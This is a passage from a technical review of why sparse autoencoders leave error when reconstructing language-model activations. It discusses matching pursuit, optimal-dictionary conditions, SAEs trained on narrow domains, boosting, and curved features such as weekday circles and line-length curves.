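Training the SAE with a better encoder from the start avoids the limits of a frozen dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* does this with matching pursuit. Unlike in gradient pursuit, each latent's strength is its dot product with the current remainder, and choosing later latents does not change it unless the same latent is chosen again. The encoder has no weights of its own because it uses the decoder's directions to choose latents. Training passes through all the steps, so the dictionary adapts to the sequential search.

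The researchers compared matching pursuit with ordinary SAEs on four image models, using dictionaries with 25 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. At similar numbers of active latents, matching pursuit consistently explained more of the variance. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more overall than those of ordinary SAEs, but the latents it activated together overlapped less. A one-pass encoder would have trouble using such a dictionary because it cannot account for one latent's contribution before choosing the next.

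A synthetic test used 20 concepts, made up of 11 parents and the nine children of three of them, with three children each. Standard SAEs merged some children with their parents, while matching pursuit recovered the hierarchy unless concepts on the same level overlapped too much. The researchers caution that matching pursuit assumes a hierarchy and may do worse on flat or heavily entangled features.

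They take the higher explained variance as indirect evidence that matching pursuit recovers some of the dark matter. In their main results, they report only the total $R^2$ and don't split the remaining error into linear and nonlinear parts, so the gain could have come from reducing either part. They also credit Engels and colleagues with identifying features that a linear encoder cannot recover, but Engels and colleagues found only error that no linear map predicts. To test whether the sequential encoder reduces the nonlinear part, one could train a matching pursuit SAE on the same Gemma layer and with the same $L_0$ as an existing SAE, then fit a linear map to its errors.

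Even a large reduction in the nonlinear error would not show that the new dictionary contains the model's own features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for a fixed number of active latents, the dictionary with the best reconstruction can have directions that each mix several concepts.

### What an optimal dictionary leaves in the error

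Even if the encoder always finds the best code and training has found the best dictionary, some features may still end up in the error, because representing them would increase the sparsity penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. Dorrell works out when this can happen for the $L_1$ penalty.

Consider a missing feature with direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, and let $\bar{s}$ be its strength minus its average and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its strength. For every latent, with direction $\mathbf{w}$, an optimal dictionary has to satisfy

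$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\min\bar{s}\ \le\ -\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\max\bar{s},$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which that latent is inactive. If the condition fails, the latent could reduce the loss by also responding to the missing feature. A stronger penalty (a larger $\lambda$) makes the condition easier to satisfy, so more can remain in the error.

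For a feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, always with strength $a$ and independently of the latent, the condition becomes

$$-\frac{\lambda}{a\,p}\ \le\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{a(1-p)} .$$

A rare feature five times as strong as $\lambda$ can therefore stay in the error if its overlap with every latent is below about 0.2. Random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02, so most rare features would easily meet this condition.

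Features in a hierarchy behave differently. If "labrador" is never active without "dog", its strength is always zero when the dog latent is inactive, and the allowed range shrinks to a single value. The best dog latent then tilts towards the labrador direction, even if the model represents the two concepts in perpendicular directions. The dictionary's direction for "dog" is therefore slightly wrong, which would count as introduced error even though the optimisation worked perfectly.

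These conditions concern changes to latents that are already in use. Dorrell shows that adding a new latent lowers the loss whenever the error on some input is longer than $\lambda$. A strong feature can therefore stay missing only while the dictionary has no spare latents, and a wider SAE should learn it. But some error remains even with unlimited width. With one latent per activation, the $L_1$ penalty makes each reconstruction shorter than its activation by $\lambda$. This would leave an error of constant length, though a largely linear one if the activations are all about the same length.

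The Gemma Scope SAEs instead have a penalty on the number of active latents. If the directions are perpendicular, activating a latent with strength $f$ removes $f^2$ from the squared error and adds a fixed penalty $\mu$. The best code therefore leaves out every feature weaker than $\sqrt{\mu}$. With $\mu=0.09$, the threshold is 0.3, as in the earlier example, where 69% of the error was nonlinear. This error remains even though the encoder makes no mistakes and all the features are straight. A search allowed the same number of active latents would choose the same ones and leave the same error. The nonlinear error behaved this way when Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit.

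It is hard to tell whether real SAEs come close to such an optimum, because Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. He checked a related condition on pairs of latents in an SAE with an ordinary encoder, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of web text used for training. The test is lenient, because a pair can pass if one latent is active without the other on a single token. When he applied SAEs trained on web text to program code, some latents violated the condition on missing features. The clearest cases were latents that represented formatting in web text but responded to whitespace in code. On code, they left structure in the error that they could have captured.

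## Whether a narrower domain removes the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error arises because the dictionary is too small for all the features in broad text, an SAE of the same size trained on a single subject should have less of it. Training on one subject reduces the total error a lot. It is much less clear whether the nonlinear part also shrinks, because the one study that measured it is inconsistent on this point.

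### Why broad text favours frequent features

If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$ and in a direction perpendicular to all the others, giving it a latent lowers the mean squared error by $p\,a^2$. A dictionary with a fixed number of latents therefore has the lowest error when it keeps the features with the largest $p\,a^2$. A feature that appears once in a million tokens has to be about 32 times as strong as one that appears once in a thousand to lower the error by the same amount.

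*Resurrecting the Salmon* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* cites the same Anthropic research for the estimate that capturing rare concepts reliably would take a dictionary with billions of features.

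Limiting an SAE's training data to one subject makes that subject's rare features common in the data. For this reason, Muhamed, Diab and Smith train SAEs on subdomains in *Decoding Dark Matter*, and they recommend building the training set by automatically searching for relevant text. Their title uses "dark matter" in Olah's sense, to mean the rare concepts that an SAE fails to learn.

Missing features like these add to the nonlinear error only if their directions overlap with those of other features. If the autoencoder misses 25% of the variance, the earlier formula for even overlap gives a nonlinear FVU of 0.19, which is 75% of the error. If it misses 12.5%, the nonlinear FVU is 0.11, or 88% of the error. So even if all the model's features are straight, training on a narrower domain could reduce the total error while making a larger share of it nonlinear.

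### SAEs trained on medical questions

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, Charles O'Neill, Mudith Jayasekara and Max Kirkby trained JumpReLU SAEs on a narrow domain, medicine. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. About 94% of the questions came from a single collection of medical entrance exams. For the 9B model, the SAEs had between 16,000 and a million latents, and the target $L_0$ rose with width from 20 to about 650. The researchers compared the medical SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs, which are trained on general text.

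The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance at every $L_0$. It is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If a Gemma Scope SAE explains 75% of the variance, the medical one explains 86 to 90% if the increase is relative, and 90 to 95% if it is in percentage points.

The medical SAEs also did consistently better on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as before, and 0% means it predicts as badly as when zeros replace the activation. Zeros raise the model's loss so much that the score can be high even when the SAE makes predictions noticeably worse. For example, if the loss is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.5 with the SAE, the score is 95%.

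Some of the medical latents responded to infectious mononucleosis or to the hair cells of the ear. The Gemma Scope latents that the researchers list for comparison include ones for the words "often", "get" and "used". This fits the idea that a general SAE can devote few latents to medicine.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby also checked whether rescaling the reconstructions would reduce the error. The best scaling factor was close to 1 for both kinds of SAE, so the medical SAEs' advantage must come from something other than better scaling. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, if the error is perpendicular to the reconstructions.

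### A larger share or a larger amount

The researchers repeated Engels and colleagues' regressions for Gemma 2 9B across widths and $L_0$ values. They plot the results, but in the text they describe only the direction of each difference.

| Measure | Medical SAEs compared with Gemma Scope |
|---|---|
| $R^2$ for the size of the error | Lower |
| $R^2$ for the error vector | Lower |
| Nonlinear FVU | Higher |

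They conclude that the remaining error is "smaller in magnitude but more purely nonlinear". The first claim follows from the higher explained variance and the second from the lower $R^2$ for the error vector. But they also describe the nonlinear error as smaller, which conflicts with the higher nonlinear FVU in the last row. They measure nonlinear FVU the same way as before, so a higher value means more nonlinear error, not just a larger share of the total error.

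Rough numbers suggest that the nonlinear error is unlikely to have grown. Suppose the Gemma Scope SAE has a total FVU of 0.25 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.122, the level Engels and colleagues found in layer 20 on general text. If the medical SAE explains 15% more variance in relative terms, its total FVU is about 0.14. For its nonlinear FVU to exceed 0.122, at least 89% of its error would have to be nonlinear. A linear map could then predict at most 11% of the error, less than for any of the 329 SAEs in the earlier study. If the improvement is instead 15 percentage points, the medical SAE's total FVU is below 0.122, so its nonlinear FVU must be too.

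With the same numbers, the nonlinear FVU could fall by almost half, from 0.122 to 0.07, and still be a larger share of the medical SAE's error than of the broader-domain SAE's.

"Higher" may refer to the nonlinear share of the remaining error. In a summary on the website of Baseten, which lists all three researchers under its name, they claim only that the remaining error is more likely to be nonlinear. Alternatively, they may have measured the two kinds of SAE on different text; the paper does not specify which text they used for this analysis. Narrow text has less variance because whatever all medical questions share contributes none. If its variance were 60% of that of general text, the same squared error would raise the nonlinear FVU from 0.122 to 0.20.

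The comparison also has problems that affect the total error. The exam questions share a format as well as a subject, and the researchers kept the format uniform so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for the structure of the text, an advantage a general SAE doesn't have. The researchers also do not describe any held-out text. They trained on 49 million tokens from a dataset of about 50 million, so any test questions from that dataset were probably in the training data. The widest SAE had one latent for every 47 training tokens, so it may have fit those particular questions.

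The study also cannot show whether the nonlinear error stays flat with width in a narrow domain. The target $L_0$ rises with width, so wider SAEs can use more latents per token, and a higher $L_0$ lowers the nonlinear error regardless of width. An SAE with 650 active latents uses almost a fifth as many directions on each token as the activation has dimensions.

### Adapting one SAE to a new domain

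*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* includes a cleaner comparison, though it doesn't split the error into linear and nonlinear parts. The researchers trained an SAE on layer 24 of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B using educational web pages, then compared two methods of adapting it to three other kinds of text. The first method added a second SAE, with 1,024 latents, trained on the first one's error. The second continued training the whole SAE on the new text, without adding latents. Each method used a billion tokens per domain. The table gives the FVU on each kind of text, with $L_0$ in brackets.

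| Text | General SAE | With 1,024 extra latents | Whole SAE retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.429 (47) | 0.284 (52) | 0.163 (50) |
| Russian | 0.545 (57) | 0.275 (62) | 0.171 (50) |
| UN debates | 0.307 (56) | 0.226 (61) | 0.150 (50) |

Retraining removed between half and two-thirds of the error, with the same number of latents and a similar number active on each token. The retrained SAEs had a lower FVU on their own domains than the general SAE had on general text (0.281). On general text, their FVU rose to between 0.48 and 0.55. Much of the general SAE's error on these domains therefore came from having the wrong directions for them in its dictionary.

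These results give only an upper limit on the nonlinear error. It can't exceed the total error, so in the retrained SAEs it is at most 0.15 to 0.17 of the variance. A nonlinear error of 0.122, as in Gemma, would still be below that limit. Fitting a linear map to the errors of the general and retrained SAEs on the same test text would show whether the nonlinear part had fallen, at least for this model.

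The 1,024 extra latents, about five of which are active per token, removed between a quarter and half of the error. Unlike the sequential encoders discussed earlier, the second SAE's encoder takes the original activation as input, not the remainder. The two SAEs are therefore equivalent to one ordinary SAE with a slightly larger dictionary, so a more powerful encoder can't explain the improvement. Some of the new latents clearly represent features that the first SAE had missed. One responds to hydrogen chemistry, while the most similar latent in the general SAE responds to personal relationships.

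Allowing more active latents helped much less. On the UN debates, raising the second SAE's limit from 5 active latents to 50 lowered the FVU only from 0.226 to 0.202, although the combined $L_0$ rose from 61 to 106. The retrained SAE reached 0.150 with an $L_0$ of 50, so for this text, having suitable directions mattered more than using many at once.

### Training more SAEs on what remains

One can then train a third SAE on the error the first two leave, then a fourth, and so on. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, call this boosting, after a supervised learning method in which each new model corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In their version, each new SAE takes the remaining error as both input and target, and the final reconstruction is the sum of all the outputs. They used general text from the Pile, so their results concern dictionary size and the number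 of active latents, not the domain.

They tested layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two layers where Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error barely changed with SAE width. The first SAE left 8% of the variance unexplained, and eight boosted SAEs together left 0.5%. Since the nonlinear error can't exceed the total error, sums of straight directions can account for nearly all of it in this layer.

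But they do so with far more active latents. For Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, each of the eight SAEs uses 128 latents per token, or 1,024 in total. Because this exceeds the number of dimensions, the ensemble's FVU of 0.002 on this model is not evidence that the model's features are straight.

Gadgil and colleagues also trained a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble and a comparable $L_0$. On Gemma it had an FVU of 0.052, ten times that of the boosted SAEs. The wide SAE may just have been a weak baseline, since averaging the reconstructions of eight SAEs of the original width, each trained from different random initial weights, halved the FVU to 0.026. If the tenfold gap were instead due to encoding the activation in stages, then doing so would remove most of the error, which is hard to reconcile with how little gradient pursuit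 achieved.

The averages also reveal how much of the error depends on the random starting weights. As Gadgil and colleagues prove, averaging $J$ SAEs divides this part of the squared error by $J$ and leaves the rest unchanged. On Gemma, averaging eight SAEs lowered the mean squared error from 717 to 234. If $V$ is the part that depends on the starting weights, then

$$\tfrac{7}{8}V = 717-234, \qquad V\approx 552,$$

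which is 77% of the original error. The same calculation gives 29% for Pythia-160M and 18% for GELU-1L, a language model with a single layer. Most of the error of these Gemma SAEs therefore varies from one training run to the next, even though the language model and the data are the same.

This doesn't rule out curved features. If several SAEs start from different random weights and each tiles the same circle with eight latents, the borders between latents will usually fall at different angles. By the earlier formula for a tiled circle, about 95% of the squared error depends on where the borders are, so averaging across the SAEs would remove most of it. The errors would also partly average out if each SAE learned a different selection of rare, straight features.

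## How curved features can use up a dictionary

Curved features and a shortage of latents are two possible explanations for SAE error, and the first can cause the second. If an SAE covers a common curved feature with many latents, it has fewer left for rare features, and a wider SAE may use most of its extra latents on the same curve. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when this should happen and looked for signs of it in real SAEs.

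### Why an SAE tiles a circle

They first trained ReLU SAEs with an $L_1$ penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. As the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 and then 24, each latent covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. A circle could take dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

Most of this gain probably comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose four latents point up, down, left and right, and the penalty is the sum of their strengths times 0.1, the weight Michaud and colleagues use for spheres. Reconstructing a point halfway between "up" and "right" takes both latents at a strength of about 0.7, or 1.4 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of 1. Averaged over the circle, the lowest possible loss is about 0.122 with these four latents and 0.098 with an unlimited number. About 90% of that difference comes from the smaller penalty.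 The four latents reconstruct the circle with an FVU of 0.005, so tiling a curve with more latents can lower an SAE's loss even when there is almost no reconstruction error left to remove.

### Sharing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) to study how tiling affects the rest of the dictionary. Brill asked how a neural network should divide its capacity among separate parts of its training data. In the SAE version, the capacity is the $N$ latents and the parts are features.

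The model assumes that each latent responds to a single feature, that the latent's direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The loss on an activation is then the sum of the losses on its active features. If feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the SAE has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

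where $L_i(n_i)$ is the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty on that feature.

For a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength, the first latent does all the work and more latents bring nothing. The best SAE gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies follow a power law, $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank. The loss from missing features then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. (This $\alpha$ describes how quickly features become rare. It is not the fitted width exponent from the GPT-4 scaling law.)

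A curved feature can keep benefiting from more latents. The model represents this with the loss curve $L(n)=n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly and over a long range. For simplicity, every feature has the same curve. At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise the SAE could gain by moving a latent from one feature to another. The saving is $\beta p_i n_i^{-\beta-1}$, and setting it equal across features gives

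$$n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

Common features get more latents, and features beyond some rank $D$ get none, because the formula would give them less than one. Setting $n_D=1$ gives $n_i=(D/i)^\gamma$, and adding these up gives

$$N=D^{\gamma}\sum_{i\le D} i^{-\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha<\beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$, so $N$ is proportional to $D$. If $\beta<\alpha$, the sum approaches a constant, so $N$ grows as $D^\gamma$ and the number of features found grows more slowly than the dictionary. The table shows how each quantity changes with width.

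| | $\alpha<\beta$ | $\beta<\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | $N$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Loss on the features found | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Loss from missing features | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N^{-\alpha(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent for features found is $1.1/1.5\approx 0.73$, so an SAE with 64 times as many latents finds about 21 times as many features. The formula for $N$ gives roughly 500 features at 16,000 latents and 11,000 at a million. The average number of latents per feature rises from about 30 to almost 100, and the most common feature uses nearly a third of the dictionary. If $\beta$ were 2, as it is for the squared error of a finely tiled circle, the SAE would find one feature for every two latents at any large width.

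A single curved feature can use up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature had a power-law loss curve and all the others needed one latent each, with $\alpha=0.5$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the curve. A hand calculation that equates the reduction in loss from one more latent on the curve with that from one more feature gives a similar number, 3.3 million features for $\beta=0.1$. For $\beta=1$, the curve would take only about a million latents.

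With $\beta=0.1$, though, the missing features are so rare that they cause less than 1% of the remaining loss in this example, and the curve causes the rest. Tiling on this scale would be a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, but it would not make missing features a large part of the SAE error.

### Features that also vary in strength

Whether real SAEs waste latents like this depends on the loss curves of real features. Michaud and colleagues measured loss curves for synthetic features by training SAEs on one shape at a time. For higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. At that rate, a hundred times as many latents lower the loss by only about a fifth.

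The exponent of 0.05 probably makes tiling look more attractive than it is. With a penalty weight of 0.1, no SAE can get below a loss of 0.098 on a sphere of radius 1, however many latents it has. This minimum makes the curve look flatter on a logarithmic plot, but it doesn't affect the best allocation of latents, which depends only on how much one more latent reduces the loss. The relevant exponent is the one for the loss above this minimum, and that exponent must be larger than 0.05.

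When the points also varied in strength, lying between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss instead levelled off once the SAE had about two latents per dimension. The latents probably formed a basis for the subspace, with one for the positive end of each axis and one for the negative. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues call this arguably their most important observation. They think variation in strength is more realistic, because earlier work had found it in real multidimensional features. If most curved features vary like this, each takes a fixed number of latents, leaving the rest of the dictionary for other features.

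They do not explain why tiling stops, but the shape of the encoder suggests a reason. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line. A line can cut a short arc off a circle. When strength varies, however, the points fill a ring, and a latent cannot cover only a narrow range of directions at every strength. If it is active for the weakest points in its own direction, at strength 0.5, it must also be active at strength 2 for every direction within 75° on either side.

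TopK encoders don't have this restriction, since they compare latents with one another. The latent pointing closest to the activation can be selected at every strength, which divides the ring into wedges. The observation therefore applies more directly to the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope than to the TopK SAEs that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), which uses TopK to select whole blocks of directions, some curved features split across several blocks even when there were only as many blocks as features, so spare capacity can't explain the splitting.

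Some real features may also fall between the two cases. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, find that SAEs mix tiling with a shared basis. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know what happens when a low-dimensional curve ripples through many other dimensions. Even a shared basis would need many latents to represent such a curve.

### What the two exponents might be

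In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues discuss plausible values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each is active and fitted a slope between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was $-0.74$ for the SAE with 16,000 latents and $-0.57$ for the one with 32,000. They say these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if every latent matched one feature.

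That does not follow from their formula. If $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$ give $\alpha$ values of $-0.26$ and $-0.43$, but the derivation requires a positive $\alpha$. Taken literally, these slopes would put the SAEs in the harmless regime for any positive $\beta$, because $\gamma$ would be below 1.

Michaud and colleagues point out that the slopes of latents may differ from those of features. Tiling divides a common feature among many rarer latents, which flattens the sorted frequencies, but strong tiling should flatten them much more than this. In the earlier example with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, five features would account for the 10,000 most active latents of a 16,000-latent SAE. If the latents for each feature shared its inputs equally, the slope over the same ranks would be only about $-0.05$. The comparison is rough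 because some values on real curves may be much more common than others, but it is evidence against tiling on that scale.

A second estimate of $\alpha$, which they call highly speculative, comes from the scaling laws of language models themselves. If features correspond to the skills that a model picks up as it grows, $\alpha$ should equal the exponent with which the model's loss falls. Published values of this exponent are 0.07 and 0.34. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, both give the wasteful regime. At 0.07, a 64-fold increase in width would find 59 times as many features, so the waste would be hard to notice. At 0.34, it would find 26 times as many.

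No later study appears to have measured either exponent directly in a language model. The closest measurement of feature frequencies is in *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), which counts how many images activate each latent of an SAE trained on a vision model. Across seven sets of images, the frequencies fell with exponents between 1.20 and 2.32, which correspond to $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be between 0.20 and 1.32. These figures are hard to compare with frequencies per token because a latent counts as active if it responds anywhere in an image. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) assumes by default that feature frequencies in its synthetic data follow a power law.

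The exponents can also be estimated from the SAE error. In the allocation model, the total loss eventually falls at a rate set by the smaller of the two exponents. *The Geometric Wall* fits Gemma 2 errors at 50 active latents with a power law that has no constant term. Five-sixths of the way through each model, the fitted exponent is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 reported for GPT-4 at the same depth. If allocation explains these curves, the smaller exponent is roughly 0.15 to 0.2, but the fit doesn't determine whether it is $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The fit also covers only reconstruction error, whereas the $\beta$ measured on spheres comes from a loss that includes the sparsity penalty.

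### Looking for tiling in trained dictionaries

Latents that tile the same low-dimensional curve should have similar decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This is one of the layers where the nonlinear error stayed flat as SAE width increased. The similarities were much higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high.

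In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these pairs in an SAE with 262,000 latents and found that one latent in each pair never activated across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing a curve between them. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a curve during training, until the penalty eliminated one latent of each pair.

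They found many more close neighbours in an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on InceptionV1, an image classifier. However, these neighbours could be copies of the same latent. The SAE was trained with an $L_1$ penalty, which does little to discourage duplicates because two identical latents can split one activation between them without raising the penalty.

The Gemma result is good evidence against hundreds of latents crowding onto a simple circle. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14°, which is the spacing of about 26 latents placed evenly around a circle. The result is much weaker evidence about features with more dimensions, which have the slow loss curves that cause the problem. If 10,000 latents covered a sphere in seven dimensions evenly, nearest neighbours would be roughly 25° apart, with a cosine of about 0.9, so a check for extremely high similarities could miss them.

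Another test is to see what a larger SAE does with its extra latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the latents into two groups by cosine similarity to the smaller SAE's directions. Novel latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added. The others overlapped with latents it already had, so they helped only as replacements, often by representing the same information with fewer active latents.

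*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when the dictionary doubles, about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. If every feature took exactly one latent, the share would be half. In the wasteful example with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, only 1 or 2% of the larger dictionary would represent new features after doubling from 16,000 latents. A third is much closer to the harmless regime, although a cosine threshold may misclassify some finer versions of old features as new.

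The other two-thirds may not be tiling curves either. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six latents, activating two for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even though all six features are straight. The allocation model excludes this case because it assumes each latent belongs to a single feature.

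Michaud and colleagues say they do not settle which regime real SAEs are in, because they do not know the true frequencies of features or the shapes of real curved features. The limited evidence suggests the harmless regime, at least for low-dimensional features.

### Linear and nonlinear error in the two regimes

None of this work separates the SAE error into linear and nonlinear parts, so any claims about those parts are inferred from the model. In the model, features lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature with no latents leaves purely linear error. Suppose that the tiled features leave mostly nonlinear error, and that their error falls at the same rate as their loss.

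If $\alpha<\beta$, the two kinds of error should fall at the same rate. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.317 to the part of the error that shrinks as width increases. If $\alpha$ had that value, a 64-fold increase in width would cut both kinds of error by 73%, but they found no such fall in the nonlinear error.

The regime with $\beta<\alpha$ looks more like their data. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the same increase in width would cut the linear error from missing features by 77% and the nonlinear error by 19%. The latter is only slightly larger than a decline they could have overlooked. But the match is weak, since both exponents were free to vary and the toy value of $\beta$ mostly reflects a sparsity penalty, which is not part of the FVU.

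Even without tiling, curved features could leave a nonlinear error that stays constant as the dictionary grows. If their strength varies and the SAE learns a basis for each one, widening the SAE doesn't give them more latents. A point on the curve then needs several active latents, and a JumpReLU threshold drops the ones with weak values. However, straight features that fall below a threshold leave the same kind of error.

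## Curved concepts found directly in Llama 3.1 8B

SAE error gives only indirect evidence of curved features. A more direct method is to pick a concept whose values have a natural order, such as temperature, and see how the model arranges those values in activation space. Several groups have found curves this way. But a curved feature may contribute little to the SAE error, because an SAE can reconstruct a curve well while spreading it across many latents.

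### Circles for days and a curve for counting

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found their circles by clustering SAE latents with similar decoder directions. They rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These three clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. The larger Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

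To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answers 31 of the 49 prompts correctly. The researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circle too but gets only 8 of the 49 right. The researchers say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable features of this kind.

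All of these circles come from SAE reconstructions, so the SAE had captured them. They are evidence that some features have more than one dimension, but they are not evidence about the SAE's error.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer case of a curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. Changing the activation within only those six dimensions changes where the model breaks the line.

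A linear map predicted the character count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the counts do not lie on a straight line there. A representation can therefore be curved even when a linear map predicts the concept well.

Ten latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once, tile this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and two or three are active at a time. Their combined output follows the curve closely, with small kinks near the latents' directions, as expected from tiling. But the comparison uses averages over many tokens, which can hide errors that cancel out.

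### Shapes in layer 19

Bhalla and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, looked for curved representations of more concepts. They wrote short prompts that differed in little except the concept's value, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these activations, which finds the directions along which they vary most.

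| Concept | Prompt | Number of activations | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | Line |
| Temperature | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | Line |
| Day | A time and a day of the week | 420 | Circle |
| Colour | A colour's hex code | About 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Year | "The date is …" | 199 | Helix |

"Line" means that the values run in order from low to high without forming a loop, though their path through activation space can still bend.

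In each case, similar values lie near each other. But PCA would probably pick out the concept whatever the model did with it, because almost nothing else in the prompts varies. The plots also don't show how much of the variance in ordinary text these concepts account for, which is what matters for the SAE error.

Bhalla and colleagues call the shapes manifolds, a mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts that look flat from close up. They caution that the word is partly convention and "partly hope". They observe curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on, but leave open whether real activations meet the strict definition.

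They then steered the model along the shapes. For temperature, they divided the range into 5 to 10 bins, computed the centre of each bin's activations and moved a prompt's activation from one centre to the next in small steps. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly along the way, as did the colour names that the model predicted from a hex code. The shapes therefore affect what the model does. Because the path between neighbouring centres is straight, the test gives better evidence about the order of the values than about curvature.

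Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". They fitted one smooth curve through the average activation for each answer and another through the model's average output probabilities. For each pair of answers, they then compared the distance on one curve with the distance on the other.

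| Concept | Correlation using distance along the curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the fitted curve moved probability through neighbouring values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering along a straight line made it jump between values that were not neighbours. This difference is better evidence for curvature, and is stronger for ages than for weekdays, where straight-line distance does nearly as well.

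### Seven spokes or a ring

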